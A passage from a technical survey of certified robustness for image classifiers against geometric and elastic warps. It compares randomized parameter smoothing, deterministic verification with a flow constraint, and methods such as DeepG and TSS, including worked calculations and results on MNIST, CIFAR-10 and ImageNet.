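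Their second combination is a rotation, then a scaling, then a translation by (t₁, t₂), with the norm

√(2 + 2α² − 4α cos θ + t₁² + t₂²).

They allow rotations up to 10 degrees, scaling up to 20% and translations with t₁² + t₂² ≤ 0.1, which is a distance of 0.316, or 4.4 pixels on MNIST and 5.1 on CIFAR-10. The worst case is α = 1.2 at the full angle and the full shift:

√(2 + 2.88 − 4.727 + 0.1) ≈ 0.503.

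At this radius, the network has a certified accuracy of 79.78% on MNIST and 50.41% on CIFAR-10.

These figures are conservative because the certified region is a six-dimensional ball and the combined warps fill only part of it. A radius of 0.503 also covers pure rotations up to about 20 degrees and pure translations up to 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, which the task does not require. Some images that fail the test may still be safe against the combined warps. The corollary also allows noise directly on θ, α and the two shifts, which would fit this set more closely, but the resulting network would have no guarantee for shears.

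### Warps built from cosine waves

Affine warps keep straight lines straight. To allow warps that bend them, Alfarra and colleagues build displacement fields from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes any table of numbers as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. One table holds the horizontal displacements and another holds the vertical ones. In each table they keep only the lowest k × k frequencies and set the coefficients of the others to zero, which leaves 2k² coefficients across the two tables. All their experiments with this truncated basis use k = 2, so each field has eight parameters.

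Let C(x) = cos(π(x + 1)/2), which falls from 1 at the left edge through 0 in the middle to −1 at the right edge. Apart from constant factors, the two components of the field are

v₁(x, y) = a₀ + a₁C(x) + a₂C(y) + a₃C(x)C(y),

v₂(x, y) = b₀ + b₁C(x) + b₂C(y) + b₃C(x)C(y).

The coefficients a₀ and b₀ translate the image. Horizontally, a₁ stretches or squeezes the image, a₂ slides its rows past each other, and a₃ stretches the top while squeezing the bottom, or the reverse. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ have the corresponding vertical effects.

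No term has more than half a wave across the image, so the family contains no local warps. If a field in the family is zero on any 2 × 2 block of pixels, it is zero everywhere. C(x) and C(y) each take two different values on the block, so the four equations for a₀ to a₃ have only the zero solution. The same holds for b₀ to b₃. Like the affine family, this one therefore cannot rotate a patch while leaving the rest of the image fixed.

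The two families are similar because half a cosine wave looks much like a straight line. The best multiple of C(x) reproduces 98.6% of the squared size of the linear field x, so the cosine family with k = 2 is roughly the affine family plus the two mixed terms. Neither family contains the other, although Alfarra and colleagues describe the cosine family as more general. The cosine fit to a linear field is off by about 19% at the edges of the image, so a certificate for cosine warps does not formally cover any rotation.

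Some fields in the family fold the image. Take a single half-wave of amplitude A in the horizontal direction. Since C(x) equals −sin(πx/2), the warp is

T(x) = x − A sin(πx/2),

and its slope is 1 − (πA/2) cos(πx/2). The slope is smallest in the middle of the image, where it equals 1 − πA/2. This is negative when A exceeds 2/π ≈ 0.637, or about 10 pixels on CIFAR-10. At A = 0.8, for example, the pixels at x = −0.25 and x = 0.25 take their colours from 0.056 and −0.056, so they have swapped sides. With the opposite sign the half-wave never folds the image, but it makes the outer pixels read from beyond the border.

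Folding can start at a smaller coefficient norm when several terms act together. If a₁ and a₃ both equal 1/π, their effects add up to 2/π along one edge of the image, and the norm of the coefficient vector is only √2/π ≈ 0.45. With a basis of cosines of height 1, as in the formulas above, no shorter vector can fold the image, because the slopes it produces are too small to cancel the identity part of the warp. The noise often exceeds this norm. At σ = 0.6, the highest level plotted for CIFAR-10, a₁ alone exceeds 2/π in about one draw in seven.

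### What a cosine radius means

Alfarra and colleagues write that at a coefficient radius of 0.2, parameter smoothing certifies 90% of images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure raises no problem, but the best CIFAR-10 entry in their appendix table is 69.5%, and 80% still appears in the text of the published conference version. The table is probably more reliable, since the figures in the text are round numbers that describe a plotted curve.

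A larger problem is that the paper does not state how it normalises the basis, which leaves the unit of the coefficients unclear. Two common conventions give very different displacements. If each cosine wave has height 1, as above, a coefficient a₀ = 0.2 translates a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 in rescaled coordinates, or 3.2 pixels. In the orthonormal convention, each wave has an ℓ2 norm of 1 over the whole image, so the constant wave has the value 1/32 at every pixel and the same coefficient translates the image by 0.1 pixels.

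Under the orthonormal convention, the norm of the coefficients equals the ℓ2 norm of the displacement field. A radius of 0.2 would then be a field norm of 3.2 pixels, and no pixel could move by more than about 0.3 pixels. Full-field smoothing can already certify a norm of that size, so reducing 2,048 parameters to eight would have achieved little.

The reported results fit cosines of height 1 better than the orthonormal convention. On MNIST, the average certified radius rises to 0.38 at σ = 0.2 and falls back to 0.31 at σ = 0.4, so the stronger noise must substantially impair recognition. In the orthonormal convention, that noise would smoothly shift a typical pixel by only about half a pixel. Networks that Alfarra and colleagues trained on translations easily remained accurate under noise of 2.8 pixels. This evidence is indirect, and only the code that generates the fields could settle which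 convention was used.

If the cosines do have height 1, a radius of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 covers translations up to 3.2 pixels. It also covers the field with a₀ to a₃ all equal to 0.1, or 0.1(1 + C(x))(1 + C(y)). This field moves one corner by 6.4 pixels and the centre by 1.6, and falls to zero along the two edges that don't touch that corner. A warp with only eight coefficients can't be much more local than this.

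Even with a known unit, eight coefficients are harder to interpret than an angle. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this and show samples from the certified region instead of translating the radius into a physical quantity. They compare the samples to different handwritten digits on MNIST and to ripples on CIFAR-10. Half a wave is not enough to make a ripple, so either some of the samples fold the image or the waves in the code differ from those described in the paper.

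The same difficulty came up when *3DeformRS* extended parameter smoothing to point clouds. It certifies four networks against rotation, translation, shearing, tapering, twisting and general affine warps. The code also offers squeezing and stretching, but according to its notes, the paper omits them because their certified radius is "ill defined" for interpretation. A warp can bend straight lines and still have a parameter that is easy to interpret. Twisting, for example, turns each point about a vertical axis by an angle that grows with height, so one number describes the whole deformation.

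*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) also uses readable parameters. It applies parameter smoothing to study networks that many clients train together without pooling their data. It considers realistic changes such as rotation and translation, whereas earlier work in this setting had certified robustness to pixel noise.

### Other ways to build a smooth field

A larger k would add finer waves. Waves with half-periods of 8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image require k = 5, or 50 coefficients. When k equals the image width, no coefficients are dropped. In the orthonormal convention, independent Gaussian noise on all the coefficients is then the same as independent Gaussian noise on all the displacements, so the method becomes full-field smoothing with an identical radius. Increasing k therefore leads from one method to the other, but Alfarra and colleagues test only a small k and the full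 field.

A simple change would make the case k = 2 easier to read. Replacing C(x) and C(y) by x and y gives

v₁(x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + a₃xy,

and likewise for v₂. This family also has eight parameters, and it contains every affine warp exactly. The displacements of the four corners determine the whole field, so one could put the noise on those and state the certificate in pixels of corner movement.

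For local warps, splines are a more natural choice than waves. Friedrich and colleagues, who warp skulls to change a network's classification, use cubic B-splines. Each control point in a lattice has an offset, and the displacement at any location is a weighted mean of the offsets of nearby control points, four along each axis. In a 2D image, 16 control points therefore determine each pixel's displacement, and moving one control point leaves distant parts of the image unchanged. This allows Friedrich and colleagues to change only the face by fixing the offsets in the rear half of the scan at zero.

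They use the splines for an attack, but parameter smoothing would work with splines too, because the corollary holds for any rule that turns parameters into a field. The radius would be easy to interpret. The spline weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no pixel can move further than the control point with the largest offset. A certified radius of 2 pixels would therefore cover only fields that move each pixel by at most 2 pixels. Cubic splines also reproduce linear functions exactly, so the family includes rotations, shears and scalings, unlike the cosine family.

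The number of parameters grows quickly, however. Suppose the lattice divides a CIFAR-10 image into cells of 4 × 4 pixels. Each control point then influences an area up to 16 pixels wide, which is still half the width of the image. Covering the image and its border takes 11 × 11 control points, or 242 parameters. Translating the image by 2 pixels requires moving all 121 control points by 2 pixels, so the norm of the parameters is 2 × √121 = 22 pixels. With 100,000 samples the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, so certifying this translation, even with unanimous votes, would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 5.8 pixels on each control point, which is more than the width of a cell. At that level, neighbouring control points would often cross, and many of the noisy copies would be folded.

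Friedrich and colleagues add smoothness penalties to their attack, but certification with independent noise on the control points has no direct counterpart to them. This noise does not favour smooth fields, and the certified ball contains fields in which neighbouring control points move in opposite directions. Correlated noise, with larger variance for smooth movements of the whole lattice than for jagged ones, would turn the ball into an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the smooth fields.

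## The case for bounding smooth displacement fields without noise

Ruoss and colleagues exclude jagged fields by definition rather than through the choice of noise. They try to prove that an ordinary network, without any averaging, gives the same answer on a given image under every displacement field in which no pixel shifts by more than δ and the shifts of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ (the flow constraint). A successful proof holds with certainty because the method uses no random sampling.

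In most of their experiments, δ limits the horizontal and vertical parts of each shift separately, so a pixel can take its value from anywhere in a square of side 2δ centred on it. The flow constraint compares each pixel with its neighbours above, below, left and right, again separately in the two directions. A translation has γ = 0 because all its shifts are equal. With γ = ∞ the constraint disappears, and each pixel can move independently of its neighbours.

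The proof has two stages. The first finds a region that contains every image the allowed warps can produce. In the second, a program called a verifier follows this region through the layers of the network and checks that the correct class scores highest for every image in it. Ruoss and colleagues contribute the first stage and use existing verifiers for the second. One of these, DeepPoly, keeps a linear upper and lower bound for each neuron. It is fast, but its bounds can be so loose that it fails to certify images that are safe. The other, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), uses a variable that can only be 0 or 1 to describe each ReLU neuron (which passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero) exactly. It gives an exact answer for a given box of images if it finishes, but it may take very long.

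### Exact intervals for pixel values

Within one cell of the pixel grid, bilinear interpolation gives the position (v, w) the value

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

where A, B, C and D depend on the four surrounding pixels. For a fixed v this is a straight line in w. From any point inside the cell, one can therefore move along w in one direction without lowering the value and in the other without raising it. The highest and lowest values must then occur on the boundary of the area that the pixel can reach within the cell. When this area is a rectangle, the formula is also linear along each side, so only the corners matter. For δ below 1, the square around a pixel overlaps four cells, and nine points are enough to find the exact interval.

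If δ limits the Euclidean length of the shift, the reachable area is a disc, and finding the extremes along its edge means solving a degree-four equation. Ruoss and colleagues stress that approximate roots would make the proof unsound. But the Durand–Kerner method they use is itself iterative and numerical, so strictly speaking these intervals need a margin for error. The results for squares avoid this problem.

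For a greyscale image with γ = ∞, the intervals are exact because each pixel moves independently and its value changes continuously, so every combination of values within them can be produced by some allowed field. In a colour image, one shift determines all three of a pixel's values, so the intervals also admit colours that no shift can produce. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 fields at δ = 1 to estimate this error. The resulting intervals covered 98.84% of the computed ones on CIFAR-10, but this test compares each colour channel separately, and the computed interval for a single channel is exact. The figure for greyscale MNIST is almost the same, at 99.10%, so the test probably measures how well the sampling worked and not how many impossible colours the intervals admit.

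### Adding the flow constraint

An interval records which values a pixel can take but not which shift produces each value. To use the flow constraint, the verifier needs that connection. Ruoss and colleagues provide it with two planes for each pixel, one below and one above its value:

λ₀ + λ₁vₓ + λ₂v_y ≤ pixel value ≤ υ₀ + υ₁vₓ + υ₂v_y,

where vₓ and v_y are the two parts of the pixel's shift. A small linear program chooses the lower plane that lies as close as possible to the values at the corner points without exceeding any of them. Checking the corners is enough, because subtracting a plane from the bilinear formula leaves a formula of the same kind. The upper plane works the same way.

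The shifts then enter the verifier's own optimisation problem as extra variables, along with the inequalities

−γ ≤ vₓ⁽ⁱ⁾ − vₓ⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ γ and −γ ≤ v_y⁽ⁱ⁾ − v_y⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ γ

for all neighbouring pixels i and j. An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of neighbours, which makes 6,048 inequalities on 1,568 shift variables.

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network that has two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. The limits are δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. Tracing the network's bounds back to the input shows that the correct class leads by at least

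x₁ − x₀ − 0.125.

The pixel intervals are [0, 0.25] for x₀ and [0.25, 0.75] for x₁. In the worst case both pixels equal 0.25, so the guaranteed lead is −0.125 and the proof fails.

The planes give x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, where v and w are the horizontal shifts of the two pixels. The lead is therefore at least

0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

With w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, this is again −0.125, so the planes alone do not improve the bound. But this case moves the two pixels half a pixel each in opposite directions, and the flow constraint allows their shifts to differ by only 0.25. If w is −0.5, v can be at most −0.25. The lead is then at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.0625, which proves that the answer cannot change.

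Earlier methods such as DeepG also bound pixel values by linear functions of the warp parameters. In those methods, the linear bounds help even without a flow constraint, because all pixels share the same angle or scaling factor. With free-form fields, each pixel has its own shift, and only the flow constraint relates the shifts of different pixels.

### Results on small networks

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the networks are small and convolutional. They trained one MNIST network on adversarial displacement fields (PGD training). The others had been trained with DiffAI, which optimises provable bounds against pixel noise. The table gives the percentage of images certified at δ = 0.4 for the smallest architecture, with a limit of five minutes per image for MILP.

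| Network | Verifier | γ = ∞ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST, PGD | MILP | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | MILP | 38 | 46 | 67 | 69 |

The rise from 6% to 77% on MNIST mostly reflects the weakness of DeepPoly. On the same network, MILP certifies 89% without any flow constraint, so most of the images DeepPoly failed to certify were safe even against jagged fields. The rise from 38% to 69% on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that smoothness itself matters. At γ = ∞ the average MILP run took 59 seconds, far below the time limit, so most of the failures were not time-outs. Some failures may come from the impossible colours, but many of these images probably have a jagged field that changes the network's answer.

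On CIFAR-10, the network in the table has a certification rate of 69% at γ = 0.001 but a test accuracy of 42.60%, so the certification rates cannot be certified accuracies over the whole test set. If they are shares of the correctly classified images, as is common in this field, the certified accuracy at γ = 0.001 is about 29%.

The largest network is a ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 108,000 neurons and a test accuracy of 27.70%, trained with another provable defence against pixel noise. At δ = 0.4, tightening γ from ∞ to 0.1 raised its certification rate from 72% to 76% with DeepPoly and from 87% to 89% with MILP. The average time per image rose from 77 to 394 seconds with DeepPoly and from 446 to 1,168 seconds with MILP. That is a large increase in time for a gain of two to four percentage points, though these rates had less room to improve.

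The MILP certification rate falls quickly as the allowed shift δ grows. For the small DiffAI network on MNIST with γ = ∞, it is 91% at δ = 0.3, 50% at δ = 0.5 and 5% at δ = 0.9. Training may explain where the decline begins, because the network was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3, and shifting a straight edge between black and white by δ changes the pixels beside it by up to δ.

This decline mostly reflects a real loss of robustness rather than a failure of the proof technique. At δ = 0.7, MILP certified 15% of the MNIST images in an average of 4.0 seconds, so hardly any runs can have timed out. The method is also exact for greyscale images at γ = ∞, so almost all the other images must have a displacement field within the limit that changes the network's classification. When a smoothed classifier fails to certify an image, the failure doesn't show whether such a field exists.

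### How much movement the limits allow

All of these δ values are below one pixel. The best certification rates also require fields that are almost uniform. At γ = 0.001, the shifts at opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image can differ by at most 0.062 pixels in either direction, so the field is close to a translation of less than half a pixel. At γ = 0.1, the shift can change from −0.4 to 0.4 within eight pixels, which is a local warp. The MILP rate on CIFAR-10 is then 46%, only eight points above the rate for jagged fields.

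The small γ values are harder to interpret because of how the image border is treated. Ruoss and colleagues say they study only fields that keep every pixel inside the image. Taken literally, this excludes translations, which push one edge outside. It would also limit every shift on a CIFAR-10 image to 0.031 pixels at γ = 0.001, because the left edge could not move left, the right edge could not move right, and the shifts in between could hardly differ from those at the edges. The printed linear program has no such border condition, so the certificates may still cover translations, depending on the value the code assigns beyond the border.

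Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for rotations and recommend specialised methods such as DeepG. They attribute this to the large shifts far from the centre and to a singularity at the centre that makes γ large. The second reason seems mistaken. A rotation's displacement is a linear function of position, so neighbouring shifts differ by the same amount everywhere, at most sin θ in either direction, which is 0.17 for a rotation of 10 degrees. The obstacle is δ, which would have to be about 2.9 pixels to cover 10 degrees on a CIFAR-10 image. Leaving aside the border question, the largest δ in the main experiments, 0.5, covers rotations up to about 1.8 degrees.

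They did not certify any ImageNet networks either. The intervals take no more than 0.02 seconds per image to compute, and the planes take 236 seconds. The difficulty is that ordinary ImageNet networks are not provably robust, and those trained for robustness had very low accuracy at the time.

### Certainty compared with smoothing

Full-field smoothing and the bounds of Ruoss and colleagues cover different sets of fields. If every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image shifts by 0.4 pixels in both directions, the ℓ2 norm of the field is 0.4 × √2 × 32 = 18.1 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues report full-field results on CIFAR-10 for a norm of 2 pixels. A deterministic certificate at δ = 0.4 therefore includes movements of many pixels together that are far too large for the smoothed certificate. But the smoothed certificate covers a field that moves a single pixel a distance of 2 and leaves the rest in place,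 which no δ below 1 allows.

The deterministic certificate applies to the network that a user runs, which makes a prediction in one pass, whereas smoothing certifies an average that nobody can compute exactly. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, objects to smoothing on these grounds. It puts the rate of false certificates in existing smoothing methods below 0.1%, but argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses.

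The objection is strongest where an attacker can search for the rare image with a false certificate. In other settings, a false-certificate rate of one in a thousand may matter less than the much lower accuracy of the networks that deterministic methods could handle in 2021. A classifier that misclassifies more than half of the unwarped CIFAR-10 images has little practical use, even if its certificates are certain.

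Deterministic proofs also depend on correct software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems with known answers, meant only to expose faulty verifiers. They also tightened the rules on numerical tolerance. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

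Smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box, whereas a verifier has to bound every layer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger datasets and models and achieved better certified accuracy than exact verification. The comparison is less clear for displacement fields, because full-field smoothing results also stop at CIFAR-10. Full-field smoothing also has no counterpart to γ, unless its noise favours smooth fields.

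### Deterministic verification since 2021

Networks trained for certification have improved. Ladner and colleagues list CIFAR-10 networks trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255, the same limit used for the DiffAI networks of Ruoss and colleagues. The newer networks reach about 57% accuracy on unchanged images, compared with 43% for the DiffAI networks, and a verifier could certify about 35% of all test images at that limit. Verifying them is still slow. Across six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (smaller photographs in 200 classes), 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. One competition benchmark uses an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but it changes pixel values rather than moving pixels.

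Most work on geometric verification covers warps with a few parameters. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced DeepG's single linear upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value with piecewise linear ones, which resolved up to 32% more cases of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. Super-DeepG, from *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), handles the same four warps but is designed for speed.

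DeepG bounds each pixel's value in three steps. It samples some angles and uses linear programming to fit a line below the sampled values, bounds how fast the value can change between samples, and then lowers the line until it lies below the pixel's value at every angle. The best line must touch at least one sampled value, so Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope directly, without linear programming. For the final correction, it checks a fixed grid of small intervals in one pass instead of refining them one by one. A GPU can then handle all pixels in parallel.

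For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 98% of images in 0.40 seconds each. DeepG certified the same share in 211 seconds each, about 526 times slower, but it ran on a CPU. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, both certified 65% of images, and the network classified 74% correctly. On a TinyImageNet network without geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

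Much of this precision comes from splitting the range of angles. A range of 20 degrees becomes 20 problems of one degree each, and the pixel values are much closer to linear within each one. Splitting is infeasible for free-form fields, because halving the range of every shift on a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^2,048 problems.

Other tools cover further kinds of warp. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against the changes in perspective that occur when a camera moves in front of a flat surface such as a road sign. These changes go beyond affine warps because they can make parallel lines converge. On MNIST, they verified 76% of images for sideways camera turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. For a network that recognises runways from an approaching aircraft, the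 rate was 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) comes closest to local warps. It divides a scene into objects and gives each its own rotation or translation, so the two arms of a simulated robot can turn by different angles. The pixels within each object still move together, and someone has to mark the objects beforehand.

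None of these tools allows a separate shift for every pixel. Video verification has also moved away from displacement fields. According to *NNV3* (2026), the only earlier formal verification of video classifiers restricted changes to optical flow, the field of apparent motion between frames. *NNV3* instead bounds changes in pixel values.

Repeating the 2021 experiments with current verifiers now looks easier. At γ = ∞, the intervals of Ruoss and colleagues form an ordinary box of images, which any verifier that supports the competition's standard format can take as input. The flow constraint also needs linear inequalities between input variables. The format's first version could not express these, but Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers introduced a second version in 2026 to remove such limits.

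## Whether a parameter certificate covers an image that arrives warped

A deterministic proof covers an attacker who warps a photograph and submits the result, because the network runs once on the submitted image. A smoothed classifier adds its own random warp to that image, so the original photograph is warped twice, but Alfarra and colleagues' theorem concerns an original image warped once.

Their theorem bounds how far the average E[f(I(x, p + ψ + ε))] can change with the displacement field ψ. Computing this average takes the original image x. A deployed classifier receives x′ = I(x, p + ψ) instead, and the average it computes is

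E[f(I(x′, p + ε))].

The theorem gives a parameter certificate, which covers changes to the warp's parameters as long as the classifier can still warp the original image. It gives no bound for the second average. Protection against altered photographs requires a warped-image certificate, which covers an image that is already warped when it reaches the classifier. The distinction also applies to full-field smoothing.

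### Resampling and composition

Warping an image twice differs from warping it once, partly because the second warp interpolates between pixels that the first has already blurred. The first warp can also push part of the picture out of the frame. If an attacker shifts an image five pixels to the right and the noise shifts it back, a strip five pixels wide is missing.

The other difference would remain even if the classifier knew x′ exactly at every point between the pixels. The received image has at q the value that x has at q + ψ(q). The noise makes the classifier read x′ at q = p + ε(p), so the value comes from the original position

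p + ε(p) + ψ(p + ε(p)).

The theorem covers sampling the image at p + ε(p) + ψ(p), where both displacements are evaluated at p. Composing the two warps evaluates ψ at p + ε(p) instead, so the composition gap is ψ(p + ε(p)) − ψ(p).

A translation has the same ψ everywhere, so its gap is zero. Rotations about a fixed centre also have no gap if the noise is added to the angle, because turning an image by θ and then by ε is the same as turning it by θ + ε.

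Even when the noise is on all six affine parameters or on every pixel's displacement, an attacker's rotation R doesn't invalidate the certificate if the noise is Gaussian with equal strength in all directions. The classifier samples the original image at Rp + Rε(p), whereas the theorem uses Rp + ε(p). Individual noisy copies differ, but rotating the noise doesn't change its distribution, so the two averages are equal apart from resampling error.

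The certificate does not fully cover other affine warps, because the theorem adds their parameters, but applying one warp after another multiplies their matrices. For example, scaling an image by 1.2 and then by 1.3 scales it by 1.56 overall, whereas adding the parameters 0.2 and 0.3 gives a scale of 1.5. Shears and general affine warps have the same problem.

For cosine warps, the combined warp isn't in the family. Suppose the horizontal half-wave has coefficient a₁ = 0.2 and the noise shifts the image by 0.2, or 3.2 pixels on CIFAR-10. Under the theorem, the displacement at the centre of the image is 0.2. Warping twice evaluates the half-wave 3.2 pixels further on, where it equals −0.062, so the total displacement is 0.138, a difference of one pixel. The shifted half-wave contains a sine term that no choice of the eight coefficients can reproduce.

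The flow constraint γ limits how large this gap can be. A step of one pixel across or down changes each component of ψ by at most γ, so a noise shift of εₓ across and ε_y down changes it by at most

γ(|εₓ| + |ε_y|),

or γ times the ℓ1 size of the shift. This bound is a short derivation from the definition of γ and not a published theorem. In the cosine example γ is about 0.31 and the bound is 1.0 pixels, almost exactly the true gap. With γ = 0.1 and full-field noise of 1.6 pixels per coordinate, it averages 0.26 pixels. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For a rotation by 10 degrees γ is 0.17, although under Gaussian noise the average doesn't change at all.

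### The price of composition

Some families have a rule for combining parameters. A transformation is resolvable if applying it with parameter ξ and then with θ equals applying it once with some parameter γ(θ, ξ) (a function here, not the flow constraint). Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, show how this rule enters the certificate. With ξ for the attack and θ for the noise, they define a factor M by

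∂γ/∂ξ = (∂γ/∂θ) M.

M compares the effect of a small change in the attack with the effect of a small change in the noise. If M* is its largest size over all the attacks and noise values, Gaussian noise certifies the radius

R = (σ/2M*)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

When parameters simply add, M is 1 and the usual radius returns. Scaling is different if θ and ξ are the deviations of the two scaling factors from 1. The combined factor is (1 + θ)(1 + ξ), so γ = θ + ξ + θξ. Differentiating gives

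M = (1 + θ)/(1 + ξ),

which exceeds 1 whenever the noise factor is larger than the attack's. Hao and colleagues remark that M is 1 for any transformations that commute, but scalings commute and this calculation contradicts the remark. Putting the noise on the logarithm of the scaling factor solves the problem, because logarithms add and M is then exactly 1.

Alfarra and colleagues put uniform noise on the scaling factor itself, which lets us calculate exactly how large a lead the top class needs when the image arrives already scaled. With λ = 0.5, the noise factor is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. If the image arrives scaled by 0.8, the combined factor is uniform between 0.4 and 1.2. The two distributions share 70% of their probability. The leading class can therefore lose at most 0.3 and a rival can gain at most 0.3, so the classifier's answer is safe if the lead exceeds 0.6. The parameter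 certificate for 20% scaling requires a lead of only 0.4.

Their tables show how many images meet each requirement, since at λ = 0.5 a lead of 0.4 corresponds to a radius of 20% and a lead of 0.6 to a radius of 30%. Raising the required lead from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the share of images that qualify from 90.31% to 87.70% on CIFAR-10, and from 38.8% to 33.6% on ImageNet. The composition gap for scaling is therefore real, but closing it excludes fairly few additional images, though resampling causes a separate loss.

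The factor is harder to control for affine noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so M has no maximum, and one would have to cut off the tails of the distribution. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) avoids a single worst-case factor by numerically bounding how fast the average score can change at each parameter value and adding up these rates along a path from the unwarped image to the attack. The method requires a resolvable transformation but accepts combinations of several. Two affine warps in succession make another affine warp, so the method could in principle close the composition gap for the affine certificate. It has no obvious use for cosine warps, which lack a combination rule.

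Korzh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, against 28% for *TSS*. But *TSS* reports 50% for all shifts up to a distance of 100 pixels, which includes all the shifts in the smaller range. The difference between the two methods probably depends heavily on the noise level and the trained network.

### How rigid certificates pay for resampling

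Resampling error is a change in pixel values, and ordinary randomized smoothing certifies against such changes. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, combine pixel noise with noise on the transformation parameters. Suppose an attacker rotates an image by γ degrees and the noise rotates it by a further β. They bound the ℓ2 distance between the resulting image and the original rotated once by β + γ. If this distance is at most E, a classifier whose output is unaffected by pixel changes up to size E gives both images the same label. The two rotations then have the same effect on its output as a single rotation by β + γ, as the theorem requires.

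They obtain such a classifier by smoothing a network over Gaussian pixel noise, and then smooth the result again over random rotations. One MNIST image requires 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each, or two million runs of the network.

The error E is tiny, averaging 0.34 in their experiments on CIFAR-10 when they bound it separately for each image. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it would change each value by about 1.6 steps on a scale of 255. These figures include the effect of two measures they take to reduce the error: blurring the images slightly and blacking out the border, where rotation loses information.

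Guaranteeing that the classifier ignores this small error lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to withstand both rotation and pixel noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 56%. With a common bound of E = 0.55, which holds for at least 99% of images, the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 30% for rotations up to 10 degrees and 25% for rotations up to 30 degrees.

Fischer and colleagues also tried smoothing over rotations while ignoring the resampling error, which takes less computation. This gives no certificate, but it works well as a defence. They took 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees for each CIFAR-10 image and kept the most damaging. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed version classified 85% of the attacked images correctly. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, while the smoothed version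 scored 76% on the attacked images. They tested both classifiers on the same attacked images, so an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might do more damage. Still, the experiment suggests that warping an image twice usually does little harm, and that the main difficulty is proving this.

*TSS* avoids the second rotation by having the smoothed classifier add only pixel noise to the image it receives. To certify a range of angles, the program rotates the original image by many closely spaced angles and computes the certified radius for pixel changes at each one. It then proves that the image at every angle in between lies within the certified radius of one of these rotated images.

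For this last step, the program samples more angles within each gap and bounds how fast the pixel values can change between them. On CIFAR-10, the developers use 556 angles and 200 finer steps in each gap. The finer steps don't require running the network, and the bound takes less than two seconds per image to compute. However, each of the 556 angles can require running the network on up to 10,000 noisy copies.

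For translations, *TSS* needs none of this. It rounds every shift to whole pixels, which avoids interpolation, and fills the border with a mirror image of the picture. Two shifts in a row then equal a single shift by their sum. This would fail with a black border, because any part of the picture shifted out of the frame would be lost.

Hao and colleagues treat rotation and scaling as non-resolvable because of interpolation, and approximate them with a neural network. This surrogate network encodes the image and the parameter separately, adds the two codes and decodes the sum into a transformed image. The smoothed classifier puts noise of strength σ₁ on the parameter and extra noise of strength σ₂ on the code. The certified radius is then (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/(2M*), where M* is the largest value of

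√(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures how far the transformation departs from addition in the space of codes. If D is zero, the radius is the usual one. A larger D requires more of the extra noise, which blurs the image and lowers accuracy. In a further theorem, the radius shrinks in proportion to the surrogate's error.

### Why these methods do not extend easily to elastic warps

*TSS* relies on rotation having only one parameter. The cosine family has eight, so even ten values per coefficient would require sampling 100 million warps, each with its own round of pixel noise.

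The method of Fischer and colleagues needs no such grid, but its bound E would have to cover both the composition gap and the resampling error. They note that their theorem applies when parameters add, at least up to a small error, and that a rotation combined with a translation often does not meet this condition.

As a rough estimate, suppose neighbouring colour values in a CIFAR-10 image typically differ by 0.05. Reading every pixel one position off then changes the image by about 0.05 × √3072 = 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm, so the bound of 0.55 would cover a misplacement of about a fifth of a pixel. With noise shifts of around 3 pixels, the attack field would need a γ of roughly 0.06 or less. It might therefore be possible to certify very smooth elastic warps, at the low accuracies that come with certified pixel robustness.

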